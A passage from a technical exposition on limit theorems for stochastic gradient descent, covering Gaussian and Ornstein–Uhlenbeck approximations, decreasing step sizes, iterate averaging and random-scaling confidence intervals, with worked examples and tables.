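The formula uses the values of m but not its derivative, so it makes sense for Brownian paths. The solution also depends continuously on m. If two noise paths stay within δ of each other up to time T, the gap between their solutions at any time up to T is at most δ plus ‖A‖ times the integral of the gap up to that time, where ‖A‖ is the largest eigenvalue of A. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the gap by δe^{‖A‖T}.

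The continuous mapping theorem therefore carries the limit across. If M_η converges weakly to Brownian motion with covariance matrix Σ, then U_η converges weakly to the solution of

dU = −AU dt + Σ^{1/2} dW, U(0) = 0.

The minus sign in front of M_η disappears because Brownian motion and its negative have the same law. *Martingale proofs of many-server heavy-traffic limits for Markovian queues* (Pang, Talreja and Whitt, 2007) uses the same argument for a queue with unlimited servers. Customers leave such a queue at a rate proportional to the number present, so departures pull the queue length back to its mean, just as the gradient pulls the parameters back to x*.

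### General smooth losses

For other losses, the parameters are still a continuous function of the noise if the gradient is Lipschitz. *Continuity of a queueing integral representation in the M1 topology* (2010) proves continuity for equations of the form y(t) = m(t) + ∫₀ᵗ h(y(s)) ds with any Lipschitz function h, even under a weaker distance that allows for jumps. In SGD, the noise path in this equation is −√η M_η, which shrinks to zero. Continuity therefore gives the first level of the result, the convergence to gradient flow shown in the previous section.

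The second level describes the deviation from gradient flow, for which continuity is not enough. One needs the derivative of the map from noise to parameters, much as the delta method in statistics uses the derivative of a function to find the limiting distribution of a transformed estimate. A Taylor expansion supplies it:

∇L(x) − ∇L(x̄) = ∇²L(x̄)(x − x̄) + q, with |q| ≤ K|x − x̄|²,

where K depends on how fast the Hessian changes. Grönwall's inequality first shows that the largest value of |U_η| up to time T stays bounded in probability. Then x − x̄ is of order √η and q is of order η. After division by √η, the remainder contributes at most KT√η × (the largest |U_η|²) over the whole run, which tends to zero. What is left is a linear equation, and the argument for the quadratic loss applies with ∇²L(x̄(t)) in place of A. The limit satisfies

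dU = −∇²L(x̄(t)) U dt + Σ(x̄(t))^{1/2} dW.

So for small η the parameters at time t are roughly x̄(t) + √η U(t), where x̄ is not random and U is Gaussian. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman prove this for any fixed batch size. They assume that the gradient flow stays in a bounded region where the Hessian is Lipschitz, that the iterates stay there with probability tending to one, and that the noise has bounded fourth moments. The starting point may be random if its spread is of order √η.

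To solve the equation for U, let Φ(t) be the matrix that solves dΦ/dt = −∇²L(x̄(t))Φ with Φ(0) equal to the identity. Then

U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Φ(t)Φ(s)⁻¹ Σ(x̄(s))^{1/2} dW(s).

The matrix Φ(t)Φ(s)⁻¹ maps a small displacement at time s to the displacement it becomes at time t under gradient flow, so U(t) is the sum of all earlier errors, each carried forward to time t. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Infinite Variance* (Blanchet, Mijatović and Yang, 2025) uses this form of the solution and points out that the theorem does not require a convex loss, because it concerns deviations from a path rather than from a minimum.

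The one-weight model of the earlier sections has Hessian 1 and noise variance 2d²e^{−2t} + s² along the gradient flow, where d is the initial gap. The variance of U(t) is then

2d²te^{−2t} + (s²/2)(1 − e^{−2t}).

With d = 1 and perfect labels, the limiting variance rises from zero to a peak of 0.368 at t = ½ and then falls, because the noise fades as the weight approaches its target. The exact variance of the weight at t = ½, divided by η, is 0.375 for η = 0.01 (50 steps) and 0.452 for η = 0.1 (5 steps). The limit is 2 percent too low for η = 0.01 and 19 percent too low for η = 0.1.

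Negative curvature amplifies deviations instead. Suppose a run starts at the top of a ridge, where L(x) = −½x² and the noise variance is 1. Gradient flow stays there, but the variance of the SGD parameter at time t is about η(e^{2t} − 1)/2. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.18 at t = 1 and 1.4 at t = 3. If the loss is not close to quadratic over that distance, the Taylor expansion fails. The theorem still holds for every fixed T as η tends to zero, but the learning rate needed for it to be accurate shrinks exponentially with T.

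### Older versions of the theorem

The two-level result predates deep learning and comes from stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that look for the root of a function using noisy evaluations. Li, Tai and E (2019), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, trace both levels to Harold Kushner and co-authors, who used the deviation process to study rates of convergence from the late 1970s. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) cites a 1986 version by Georg Pflug, and 1982 work by Albert Benveniste and Gabriel Ruget that used the limiting Gaussian process to judge how well an algorithm tracks a moving target. Constant steps suit that task because an algorithm with vanishing steps eventually stops adapting. The standard treatment for data with memory is *Adaptive Algorithms and Stochastic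 Approximations* (1990) by Benveniste, Michel Métivier and Pierre Priouret, which relies on the Poisson equation introduced in the previous section.

Yazhen Wang (2017) calls the result a gradient flow central limit theorem in *Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms*, later published with Shang Wu. Wang compares SGD with two stochastic differential equations (SDEs), one whose noise covariance depends on the current random state and one whose noise covariance is evaluated along the gradient flow. The two solutions differ by order η/b, while each differs from gradient flow by order √(η/b), so both have the same limiting deviation U. A central limit theorem at this scale therefore cannot be used to decide which equation better models SGD.

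Wang lets the batch size b tend to infinity as η tends to zero, on the condition that bη|log η| also tends to zero. Even without noise, gradient descent differs from gradient flow by order η because its steps have finite length. The random deviation is of order √(η/b), so the ratio of the step-size error to the random deviation is of order √(ηb), which tends to zero under Wang's condition. With η = 0.01, √(ηb) is 0.1 for a batch of one and 3.2 for a batch of 1,000. In large-batch training, most of the distance from gradient flow may therefore come from the finite steps rather than the noise. Measuring deviations from a noiseless gradient descent run with the same η removes the step-size error.

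### Matching one step to a generator

A second route to the limit never considers the noise path on its own. It treats the parameters as a Markov chain and compares a single step with the behaviour of a diffusion over a short time. For a diffusion dX = β(X) dt + C(X)^{1/2} dW, the generator is the operator that gives the expected rate of change of a smooth function f of the state:

Gf(x) = β(x)·∇f(x) + ½ trace(C(x)∇²f(x)).

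For a chain with time step η, the counterpart is the expected change in f over one step, divided by η. Expanding f to second order shows that this depends on the mean and the second moment of the step, plus a remainder that matters only if large jumps are too frequent. Daniel Stroock and S. R. S. Varadhan turned this comparison into a limit theorem for whole paths, Theorem 11.2.3 of their book *Multidimensional Diffusion Processes*. Lanconelli and Lauria (2022), in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic gradient descent*, use a version with these conditions, where the limits hold uniformly over bounded regions:

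- The conditional mean of a step, divided by η, tends to β(x).
- The conditional second-moment matrix of a step, divided by η, tends to C(x).
- For some p > 2, the conditional p-th moment of a step, divided by η, tends to zero.
- The limiting SDE has only one solution in law.

The chain then converges weakly to that solution. The proof uses the fact that, for a diffusion X, f(X(t)) minus the time integral of Gf(X) is a martingale. The chain nearly has this property, its limit has it exactly, and the uniqueness condition ensures that only one process does.

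The method yields gradient flow when applied directly to SGD. The mean step is −η∇L(x), so β = −∇L. The second moment is η²(Σ(x) + ∇L(x)∇L(x)ᵀ), which tends to zero after division by η, so C = 0.

Applied to the deviation U_η, it recovers the second level in a few lines. Suppose that U_η = u when the gradient flow is at x̄. Up to terms that vanish, the mean change in U_η over the next step, divided by η, is

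−(∇L(x̄ + √η u) − ∇L(x̄))/√η,

which tends to −∇²L(x̄)u. The covariance of the change, divided by η, is Σ(x̄ + √η u), which tends to Σ(x̄). The p-th moment, divided by η, is of order η^{p/2 − 1} and vanishes. These are the coefficients of the linear equation for U. The calculation is shorter than the first route but needs the Markov property. The first route needs only a limit for the noise path, so it can also handle noise that depends on the past in more complicated ways.

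Lanconelli and Lauria want a limit that keeps the noise at full size, so they change the chain. They fix a reference learning rate h and study

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇L(x_k) − √(ηh) ξ_k

as η tends to zero. The second moment of a step, divided by η, now tends to hΣ(x), and the chain converges to the solution of dX = −∇L(X) dt + (hΣ(X))^{1/2} dW. They present this as a rigorous justification for using Gaussian noise in SDE models of SGD. It does show that the Gaussian form arises from adding up many small errors, whatever their distribution. But the chain is SGD only when η = h. For smaller η its noise is too large for the step size, and SGD could match it only with a batch of η/h examples, which is less than one. The theorem therefore does not say how close SGD with learning rate h is to the SDE.

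### Noise that depends on the state

In the SDE just described, the noise coefficient depends on the random state X, whereas in the linear equation for U it depends only on the non-random path x̄(t). The integral of a random coefficient against a noise path is not a continuous function of that path. So even if we write the gradient noise as a coefficient times a standardised error and take the limit of the standardised noise path, we cannot apply the continuous mapping theorem again.

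Coin flips give an example. Let M be the cumulative noise path of a fair ±1 sequence, and multiply each increment of M by the value of M just before it. Since every squared increment equals η, the sum of these products up to time t is exactly

½(M(t)² − t).

If we join the values of M by straight lines and integrate the resulting path against itself, ordinary calculus gives ½M(t)². The interpolated path never differs from M by more than √η, but the two integrals differ by t/2 at every learning rate.

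Thomas Kurtz and Philip Protter (1991) found general conditions under which the integrals do converge. The coefficient and the noise path must converge jointly, and each noise path must split into a martingale whose expected quadratic variation stays bounded and a remainder whose expected total variation stays bounded. The path with jumps meets the second condition because it is a martingale with quadratic variation t. The joined-up path does not, because it is no longer a martingale and its total variation is 1/√η per unit of time. SGD computes each gradient before it draws the next error, so its noise corresponds to the first integral, which becomes an Itô integral in the limit.

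When the noise is small, the choice of integral has little effect. In the one-weight model with perfect labels, the noise coefficient in the SDE is √(2η)(w − m). Using the second kind of integral would change the drift from −(w − m) to −(1 − η)(w − m), a difference of 1 percent when η = 0.01.

An SDE with a state-dependent coefficient also needs a unique solution. The equation dX = |X|^{1/4} dW with X(0) = 0 has one solution that stays at zero and others that leave it, so even if the coefficients converge, that does not determine which solution a sequence of chains approaches. Lanconelli and Lauria rule this out by assuming that the gradients are Lipschitz and that the second derivatives of Σ are bounded. The second assumption makes the square root of Σ Lipschitz, which guarantees uniqueness. The one-weight model satisfies this assumption because its noise variance is quadratic in w.

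### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process near a minimum

If the run starts at a minimum x* with a positive-definite Hessian A, gradient flow stays there and the equation for U has constant coefficients. Its solution is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a Gaussian process in which noise pushes the state away from zero and a linear force pulls it back. Its covariance approaches the matrix Γ that solves the Lyapunov equation

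AΓ + ΓA = Σ,

where Σ is the noise covariance at x*. In coordinates that make A diagonal, with curvatures a_1, a_2, …, the entries are Γ_ij = Σ_ij/(a_i + a_j). Along each axis, the variance is the noise variance divided by twice the curvature. The average excess loss, ½η trace(AΓ), equals η trace(Σ)/4 and does not depend on the curvature, since the parameters spread further in flat directions but gain less loss per unit of distance.

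A run that starts elsewhere needs time to forget its starting point. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, study smooth, strongly convex losses and discard a number of initial steps proportional to (1/η)log(1/η), enough to make the remaining effect of the start much smaller than √η. Over any fixed span of training time after that, (x − x*)/√η converges to a stationary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the noise needs only finite second moments. If the noise at the minimum has a finite p-th moment for some p > 2, Keslin and Wu can also construct the two processes on the same probability space so that the largest gap between them is at most of order

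η^{1/2 − 1/p} log^{1/p}(1/η) + √η log(1/η).

With p = 4, ignoring the logarithms, a hundredfold cut in the learning rate shrinks this bound only about threefold. A bound on the largest gap gives error estimates for quantities that depend on the whole path, such as the probability that a parameter ever crosses a threshold, which a limit theorem alone does not. For step sizes that decrease during the run, *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also obtains an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck limit.

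When the loss is asymmetric, the fluctuations are centred slightly away from x*, because the Taylor remainder that the proof discards has a non-zero mean. In one dimension with curvature a, noise variance σ² and third derivative c, setting the average gradient to zero gives a mean displacement of about −ηcσ²/(4a²). With η = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, this is −0.0025, compared with a standard deviation of 0.07. The displacement disappears from the limit because it is of order η, while the fluctuations are of order √η.

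The √η scaling depends on positive curvature. In *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the stationary distribution reached when the number of steps goes to infinity at a fixed learning rate. For strongly convex, smooth losses and noise with finite third moments, they bound the Wasserstein distance between the rescaled distribution and its Gaussian limit by a constant times √η log(1/η). For general convex losses, they find a different scale and a non-Gaussian limit, although their error bound there depends on unproved hypotheses. The loss x⁴/4 shows why the scale changes. Its curvature at the minimum is zero, so the linear equation has no restoring force and U is a Brownian motion, which has no stationary distribution. The SDE that keeps the full gradient has drift −x³ and a stationary density proportional to exp(−x⁴/(2ησ²)), whose width is of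 order η^{1/4}.

### How good the limit is for one parameter

The quadratic L(x) = ax²/2 with independent noise of variance σ² allows an exact comparison. The update is x_{k+1} = (1 − ηa)x_k − ηξ_k, so the variance v_k follows

v_{k+1} = (1 − ηa)²v_k + η²σ².

If ηa < 2, the variance converges to the value that this recursion leaves unchanged:

v = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)).

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck limit gives a stationary variance of ησ²/(2a). The exact value for SGD is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/2), so the accuracy of the approximation depends on ηa, the product of learning rate and curvature. The table shows the case a = σ = 1, together with the correlation between successive iterates, which is 1 − ηa for SGD and e^{−ηa} for the limit.

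| η | Exact variance | Predicted variance | Exact correlation | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00503 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.223 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.150 |

The predicted variance is accurate to half a percent at η = 0.01 but is 25% too low at η = 0.5. Above η = 1 the iterates tend to jump from one side of the minimum to the other. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with one parameter cannot reproduce this, because its correlations are always positive. At η = 2 the exact variance becomes infinite, while the predicted variance is 1.

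Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the version for many parameters. The exact stationary covariance S of the parameters solves

AS + SA − ηASA = ηΣ,

and dropping the term ηASA gives the continuous-time prediction ηΓ. The error differs between directions. With η = 0.01 and curvatures of 1 and 150, the predicted variance is half a percent too low in the flat direction and four times too low in the sharp one. Liu and colleagues draw attention to the case where Σ is proportional to A, a common rough model of minibatch noise. Continuous time then predicts equal spread in every direction, while the exact solution is stretched along the sharp directions.

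The exact formula for the variance does not require Gaussian noise, but the shape of the distribution depends on the noise when η is large. Take a = 1 and coin-flip noise of ±1. At η = 0.5, the stationary value of x is a sum of independent terms ±½, ±¼, ±⅛ and so on, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Its variance is 0.333, as in the table, but unlike a Gaussian it has no tails. At η = 1, the parameter takes only the values −1 and 1. At η = 0.01, each iterate averages over roughly the last hundred errors, and the kurtosis is 2.98, close to the Gaussian value of 3.

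## Decreasing step sizes and averaged iterates

With a constant learning rate η, SGD keeps fluctuating around the minimiser x* at a distance of order √η. Shrinking the step size during the run lets the iterates converge to x*. Statisticians shrink the step size this way when x* is a quantity they want to estimate from a stream of data, such as a regression coefficient. They can then use a limit theorem for the path to work out how far their estimate is likely to be from the true value. In this setting, the number of steps n goes to infinity, and time t = k/n is the fraction of the run completed at step k.

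### Steps proportional to 1/k

Flamand and Brunel prove a path theorem for the classical choice, in which step k has size δ/k:

x_k = x_{k−1} − (δ/k) g_k.

The errors shrink roughly like 1/√k, so the path needs a growing magnification to have a random limit. Let Y_k = (k/√n)(x_k − x*), place this value at time k/n and join the values by straight lines. At the end of the run the path equals √n(x_n − x*), the quantity in the ordinary central limit theorem. If A is the Hessian and Σ the noise covariance at x*, the path converges weakly to a solution of

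dY = t⁻¹(I − δA)Y dt + δΣ^{1/2} dW.

The drift follows from multiplying the update by k/√n, which gives

Y_k = Y_{k−1} + Y_{k−1}/(k − 1) − (δ/√n) g_k.

Near the minimiser, the mean of g_k is about A(x_{k−1} − x*), so the mean change in Y is about (I − δA)Y_{k−1}/(k − 1). One unit of time contains n steps and k − 1 is about nt, which gives the factor 1/t. The term I comes only from the growing magnification and moves Y away from zero, while −δA comes from the gradient and moves Y back towards zero. Flamand and Brunel require δ to exceed 1/λ, where λ is the smallest curvature at the minimiser, so that the gradient term is larger in every direction. They then take the limit using the generator method of the previous section.

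Their assumptions on the loss are weak. It must be convex with a unique minimiser x*, and near x* it must have continuous second derivatives and a positive-definite Hessian. Elsewhere it may have kinks or flatten out, provided that the average gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from x*. Besides the global variance bound, they require the largest squared noise over a small ball around x* to have a finite mean. Instead of this last condition, they can assume that a noise moment of order slightly above two is bounded and that the noise covariance is continuous at x*. According to Flamand and Brunel, Marc Arnaudon and co-authors used the same limit theorem for Markov chains to prove an earlier functional theorem for averages on curved spaces, but needed bounded noise and strong convexity.

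The weaker assumptions cover median estimation. If the loss is the average distance |X − x|, every gradient is +1 or −1, and SGD moves its estimate up or down by δ/k at step k. For the Laplace distribution with density e^{−|u|}/2, the average gradient at x > 0 is 1 − e^{−x}. This gradient levels off far from the median, so the loss is not strongly convex on the whole line. But its curvature at the median is 1, and any δ above 1 is sufficient.

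### Why the theorem leaves out time zero

Flamand and Brunel prove convergence on every time interval [ε, T] with ε > 0, but not on intervals that start at zero. The drift contains 1/t, which is unbounded near zero, and the generator method requires the coefficients to converge uniformly. The first iterates may also lie far from x*, where the gradient is not close to linear.

The behaviour near zero still matters, because it determines which solution of the equation is the limit. With one parameter of curvature a, adding c·t^{1−δa} to any solution gives another solution for every constant c. Since δa > 1, these extra terms blow up as t falls to zero. Flamand and Brunel therefore show separately that √n(x_n − x*) stays bounded in probability, which forces the limit to approach zero at time zero and leaves only one candidate:

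Y(t) = δ ∫₀ᵗ (s/t)^{δA − I} Σ^{1/2} dW(s).

The starting point x_0 does not appear in this formula. For a quadratic loss, the starting error decays like k^{−δa}, so its contribution to the magnified path is of order k^{1−δa}/√n, which is at most of order 1/√n at every step. In that case the early iterates do not prevent convergence to the limit, and time zero is excluded more because of the method of proof and its generality than because of any lasting influence of the start.

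### The running mean and the cost of larger steps

Suppose the loss is half the average squared distance from x to the data. The Hessian is the identity, and with δ = 1 the update becomes

x_k = x_{k−1} − (x_{k−1} − X_k)/k,

which is the running mean of X_1, …, X_k. Multiplying by k/√n gives the sum of the first k centred observations divided by √n, exactly the path in Donsker's theorem. The drift I − δA is zero and the limit is Brownian motion with covariance matrix Σ. This case lies just outside Flamand and Brunel's theorem, which requires δ to be strictly greater than 1/λ, but Donsker's theorem covers it directly.

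The integral formula shows how larger steps change the estimate. The error made at time s enters Y(t) with weight (s/t)^{δa−1}, so the running mean weighs all observations equally, while a larger δ favours recent ones. With curvature 1, δ = 2 and independent noise of variance σ², the recursion has an exact solution:

x_n − x* = −(2/(n(n − 1))) × (the sum of (j − 1)ξ_j for j up to n).

After two steps, the iterates no longer depend on the starting point. The variance of √n(x_n − x*) is 1.340σ² at n = 100, compared with a limit of 1.333σ².

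For general δ and a, the limiting variance is δ²σ²/(2δa − 1). It is smallest at δ = 1/a, where it equals σ²/a², the variance of the estimate that minimises the average loss over all n examples. Any other δ multiplies this minimum by (δa)²/(2δa − 1). In the median example with δ = 2, this factor is 4/3. With several parameters, the same δ applies in every direction, so it can be far from optimal in some of them. If the curvatures are 1 and 100, δ must exceed 1, so δa exceeds 100 in the sharp direction and the variance there is more than 50 times the minimum.

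Choosing δ too small is worse. If δa is below ½, the starting error and the accumulated noise both shrink only like n^{−δa}, which is slower than 1/√n. With δa = 0.1 and no noise, about 24 percent of the initial gap remains after a million steps. The right δ depends on curvatures the user usually does not know.

The path theorem also gives the correlation between errors at different times, which a theorem for the last iterate cannot. With one parameter, the errors at steps k and n have a limiting correlation of (k/n)^{δa − ½}. The correlation between the errors halfway through the run and at the end is therefore 0.71 for the running mean (δa = 1) and 0.35 for δa = 2. A user who checks whether the last iterate has settled can expect it to move more when δ is larger, even once it is near the optimum.

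### Averaging the iterates

Polyak–Ruppert averaging avoids the tuning problem. It uses larger steps, η_k = ck^{−α} with α between ½ and 1, and returns the average x̂_n of the first n iterates. David Ruppert and Boris Polyak developed the idea independently around 1990, and Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that the average reaches the best possible limiting variance for any c.

The path to study is now the normalised sum of the errors e_k = x_k − x*:

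Φ_n(t) = (1/√n) × (the sum of e_k over the first nt steps).

At t = 1 this is √n(x̂_n − x*). To find its limit, write the gradient as Ae_k + q_k, where q_k is the error of the linear approximation, and rearrange the SGD update:

Ae_k = (e_k − e_{k+1})/η_k − ξ_k − q_k.

Summing over steps and dividing by √n gives AΦ_n(t) on the left and three terms on the right. If the steps were constant, the first term would telescope to the difference between two errors. With slowly decreasing steps, summation by parts gives almost the same result. Since e_k is typically of order √η_k, this term is of order 1/√(nη_n), or n^{−(1−α)/2}. The linearisation errors q_k are of order |e_k|², and so of order η_k, which makes their sum divided by √n of order n^{−(α−½)}. Both terms tend to zero exactly when α lies between ½ and 1.

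Only the noise term remains. Because x_k converges to x*, the covariance of ξ_k converges to Σ and the accumulated variance grows linearly. By the martingale theorem, Φ_n therefore converges weakly to A⁻¹Σ^{1/2}W, where W is a standard Brownian motion. The limit's covariance at time 1 is A⁻¹ΣA⁻¹, which does not depend on c or α.

This calculation is easy at one fixed t, but a path theorem requires the first term to be small at all times simultaneously. *Fast and Robust Online Inference with Stochastic Gradient Descent via Random Scaling* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2022) proves the path version. It points out that the remainder is a weighted sum of noise terms whose weights change with the endpoint, so it is not a martingale and Doob's inequality does not apply. The proof instead controls the remainder with moments of the noise of order at least 2/(1 − α), which means roughly fourth moments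 for α = 0.505 and sixth moments for α = 2/3.

Li, Liang and Zhang (*Online Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Data*, 2023) assume only finite moments of some order above two. Their theorem covers any algorithm that searches for the root of an average update function, including Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions from experience. The limit is G⁻¹S^{1/2}W, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the average update at the root and need not be symmetric. S is the long-run covariance of the noise, including correlations between steps. Li and colleagues handle these correlations with the Poisson equation.

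The theorem also holds when each update has extra terms of order η_k², since they add only about n^{−(α−½)} to the path. This helps with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Multiplying one factor by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the individual factors have no unique correct value. The product can have a unique correct value, and it follows an SGD-like recursion with extra terms of second and higher order in the step size.

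### Confidence intervals by random scaling

A confidence interval for one parameter depends on the scale of the error, which the limit theorem gives in terms of the unknown matrices A and Σ. A plug-in method estimates both matrices, which requires second derivatives. The batch-means method groups the iterates into blocks and measures how much the block averages vary, which requires choosing block lengths. Lee and colleagues adapt random scaling, a technique from time-series econometrics that estimates neither matrix.

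Take a single coordinate, and from here on let Φ_n, x̂_n and x* refer to that coordinate. The path theorem states that Φ_n converges to σW, where σ² is the matching diagonal entry of A⁻¹ΣA⁻¹. Now subtract from the path the straight line that joins its two ends:

B_n(t) = Φ_n(t) − tΦ_n(1).

The user can compute B_n from the iterates alone, even though Φ_n depends on the unknown x*. At step k, the first term of B_n contains −kx*/√n and the second contains +(k/n) × nx*/√n, and these cancel. By the continuous mapping theorem, Φ_n(1) and B_n converge jointly to σW(1) and σ(W(t) − tW(1)). The process W(t) − tW(1) is a Brownian bridge, a Brownian path conditioned to equal zero at both ends.

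Let V_n be the average of B_n(k/n)² over all steps k. It converges to σ² times the integral of the squared bridge, so it does not settle at σ² or at any other fixed number. Its randomness is harmless because the same σ appears in the estimation error:

√n(x̂_n − x*)/√V_n → W(1) / √(∫₀¹ (W(t) − tW(1))² dt).

The numerator contributes one factor of σ and the denominator another. What remains is a distribution without unknown constants, whose quantiles one can tabulate once and use for every problem. The covariance between W(1) and W(t) − tW(1) is t − t = 0, so the numerator and denominator are independent, and the ratio is a normal variable divided by an independent random scale. Its 97.5 percent quantile is 6.747, which gives the 95 percent interval

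x̂_n ± 6.747 √(V_n/n).

V_n is small, which offsets most of the difference between the multiplier 6.747 and the usual 1.96. The squared bridge has mean t(1 − t), whose integral over [0, 1] is 1/6, so the root-mean-square half-width is 6.747/√6 = 2.75 times σ/√n. By this measure, the interval is about 40 percent wider than it would be if σ were known.

An ordinary central limit theorem for x̂_n would not justify the interval, because V_n depends on every partial sum of the run. Computing V_n still takes little memory. Expanding the square expresses V_n in terms of the average, the running sum of squared partial sums, and the running sum of k times the k-th partial sum. A program can update these after each step and discard the old iterates.

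Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated logistic regression with 100,000 observations, c = 0.5 and α = 0.505. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and recorded how often a nominal 95 percent interval for the first coefficient contained its true value.

| Method | Coverage, 5 parameters | Coverage, 200 parameters | Interval length, 200 parameters | Seconds, 200 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
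| Random scaling | 93.0% | 91.9% | 0.066 | 170 |
| Batch means | 82.4% | 64.4% | 0.027 | 11 |
| Plug-in | 95.3% | 94.4% | 0.053 | 955 |

With 1,000 repetitions, chance alone moves the coverage by about 0.7 percentage points, so the coverage of random scaling is measurably below 95 percent. The plug-in method gives more accurate coverage with shorter intervals, so the main reason to use random scaling is that it takes less computation. It needs no second derivatives, and computing an interval for one of 800 coefficients took only 11.7 seconds. In the linear regressions, the coverage of random scaling also changed little with c and α, while the coverage of batch means was about 15 points below 95 percent at α = 0.667.

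Other functions of the bridge can replace V_n, as long as doubling the bridge doubles the resulting scale. Li and colleagues integrate the bridge against 1, t, t², t³ and t⁴. The five integrals are jointly normal in the limit, with a known covariance matrix multiplied by σ². Standardising them and averaging their squares gives σ² times a chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom, divided by five. The ratio then has Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The expected half-width of the confidence interval is 2.446σ/√n, and no method of this kind can get below 1.960σ/√n. Using more polynomials brings the width closer to that bound, but can make coverage less stable in finite samples.

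### How fast the path becomes Brownian

The limit theorem does not indicate how many steps are enough for a good approximation. Li, Liang and Zhang (2026) address this in *Weak Convergence Rates for Partial-Sum Processes of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*. For martingale-difference noise and steps ck^{−α}, they bound the Prokhorov distance between the law of one fixed linear combination of the coordinates of Φ_n and the law of its Brownian limit. This distance is essentially the smallest ε for which the two random paths can be constructed together so that they differ by more than ε with probability at most ε. The bound is the sum of four terms.

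| Source of error | Order after n steps, without logarithms | Meaning of the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Changing noise covariance | n^{−γ} | The accumulated covariance misses its straight line by at most order n^{−3γ} |
| Rare large errors | n^{−(p−2)/(2(p+1))} | The noise has bounded conditional p-th moments, p > 2 |
| Smoothing by the algorithm | n^{−(1−α)/2} | α is the rate at which the steps shrink |
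| Nonlinear gradient | n^{−(α−½)q/(q+1)} | The 2q-th moment of e_k is of order η_k^q, with 1 ≤ q ≤ p/2 |

The first three terms carry an extra factor of √(log n). The exponents for smoothing and nonlinearity come from the same two remainders as in the derivation above. The factor q/(q + 1) comes from converting a moment bound into a bound on the Prokhorov distance. If the q-th moment of a remainder is of order n^{−q(α−½)}, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds ε by about n^{−q(α−½)}/ε^q, and setting this bound equal to ε gives the exponent in the table.

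Li and colleagues also construct examples in which each type of error is as large as the bound allows:

- **Covariance.** The noise comes from a Brownian motion that stops if it hits zero during the last n^{1−2γ}/4 steps. This happens with probability of order n^{−γ} and removes an expected share n^{−3γ} of the variance. The final sum is then exactly zero with probability of order n^{−γ}, whereas a normal variable is never exactly zero.
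- **Rare errors.** With ρ = n^{−(p−2)/(2(p+1))}, each step has a chance of order ρ/n of an error of size ρ√n. One such error moves the path by about ρ over a short time, and the chance of seeing one during the run is also about ρ.
- **Smoothing.** The loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Each error influences about n^α later iterates, so Φ_n is smoother than Brownian motion over time spans shorter than n^{α−1}. Somewhere along the run, Brownian motion moves by about √(n^{α−1} log n) within such a span, and the SGD path does not.
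- **Nonlinearity.** A rare first error puts the iterate where the gradient is almost flat, and it stays there for the rest of the run. All later noise is zero, so the limiting path is zero too.

These examples show that the four exponents cannot be improved for all problems at once, although the covariance and rare-error examples apply only when their terms dominate. They are less informative about a particular problem, because only the smoothing example uses a fixed loss and noise distribution. The other constructions change with n, and in the nonlinear one the region around x* where the gradient is close to linear shrinks as n grows.

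### Choosing how fast the steps shrink

A larger α makes later steps smaller, which keeps the iterates closer to x* and reduces the nonlinear error. But it also spreads the effect of each gradient error over more steps, which increases the smoothing error. The two exponents are equal when

α = (2q + 1)/(3q + 1),

and both then equal q/(2(3q + 1)). With q = 1 the best α is 3/4 and the rate is n^{−1/8}. With fourth moments of the iterates, q = 2, it is 5/7 and n^{−1/7}. As q grows, α approaches 2/3 and the rate approaches n^{−1/6}, which is 0.1 after a million steps. At this rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many steps. The next table shows the two terms at n = 1,000,000 in the limit of large q, with constants and logarithms left out.

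| α | Nonlinear term | Smoothing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

The overall rate is n^{−1/6} only if the other two terms are no slower. With high moments, the exponent for the rare errors approaches ½, which is large enough. The covariance term depends on how Σ(x) varies near the minimiser. In the one-weight model of the earlier sections, the noise variance exceeds its final value by 2(m − w)², whose average over the run is of order n^{−α}. This gives γ = α/3, which is 2/9 at α = 2/3 and so exceeds 1/6. If Σ(x) is known only to be Lipschitz, the direct bound on the average excess is of order n^{−α/2}. Then γ is 1/9 at the same α, and the covariance term dominates. After a million steps, n^{−1/9} is still about 0.22.

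Even a distance of 0.1 is too large to certify a 95 percent confidence interval, because it allows an error of 0.1 in probability and the interval should miss only 5 percent of the time. The factor √(log n), which is 3.7 at a million steps, weakens the bound further. The theorem also treats the dimension as fixed and does not track how its constants grow with it. In simulations, random scaling still came within a few percentage points of its nominal coverage after 100,000 steps with α = 0.505, where the nonlinear term in the table gives almost no useful bound. That term is absent in linear regression, because the average gradient is exactly linear. More generally, the interval uses only the endpoint and an integral of the path, which are less sensitive to fine detail than the Prokhorov distance. The simulation results therefore outweigh the doubt that the worst-case rate casts on the intervals.

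### Averages at a constant learning rate

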